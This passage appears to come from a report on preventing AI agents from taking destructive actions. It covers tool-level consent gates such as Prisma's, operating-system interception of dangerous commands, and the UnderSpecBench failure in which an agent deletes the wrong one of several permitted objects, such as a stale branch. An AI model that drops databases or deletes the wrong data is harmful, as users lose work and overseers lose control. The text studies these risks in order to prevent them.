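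Some companies build the limit into the tool. According to *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, Prisma's database software refuses the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a person consents. Prisma considers even this insufficient and argues that an agent shouldn't be able to start such an action at all. Ji and colleagues suggest that the operating system could also intercept dangerous commands. Crane argued that a written rule in an agent's instructions is only advice, and that the services the agent connects to must enforce the rule.

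Limits of this kind can't prevent one common failure in UnderSpecBench, in which the agent chooses the wrong object from several it is allowed to change. An agent that deletes stale branches needs permission to do so, but the system can't determine which of three stale branches the user meant. An undo period helps only if someone notices that the wrong branch is gone. The agent therefore has to ask or show its choice, unless the user has already named the branch. Ji and colleagues describe naming it as the precaution that takes the user the least effort.
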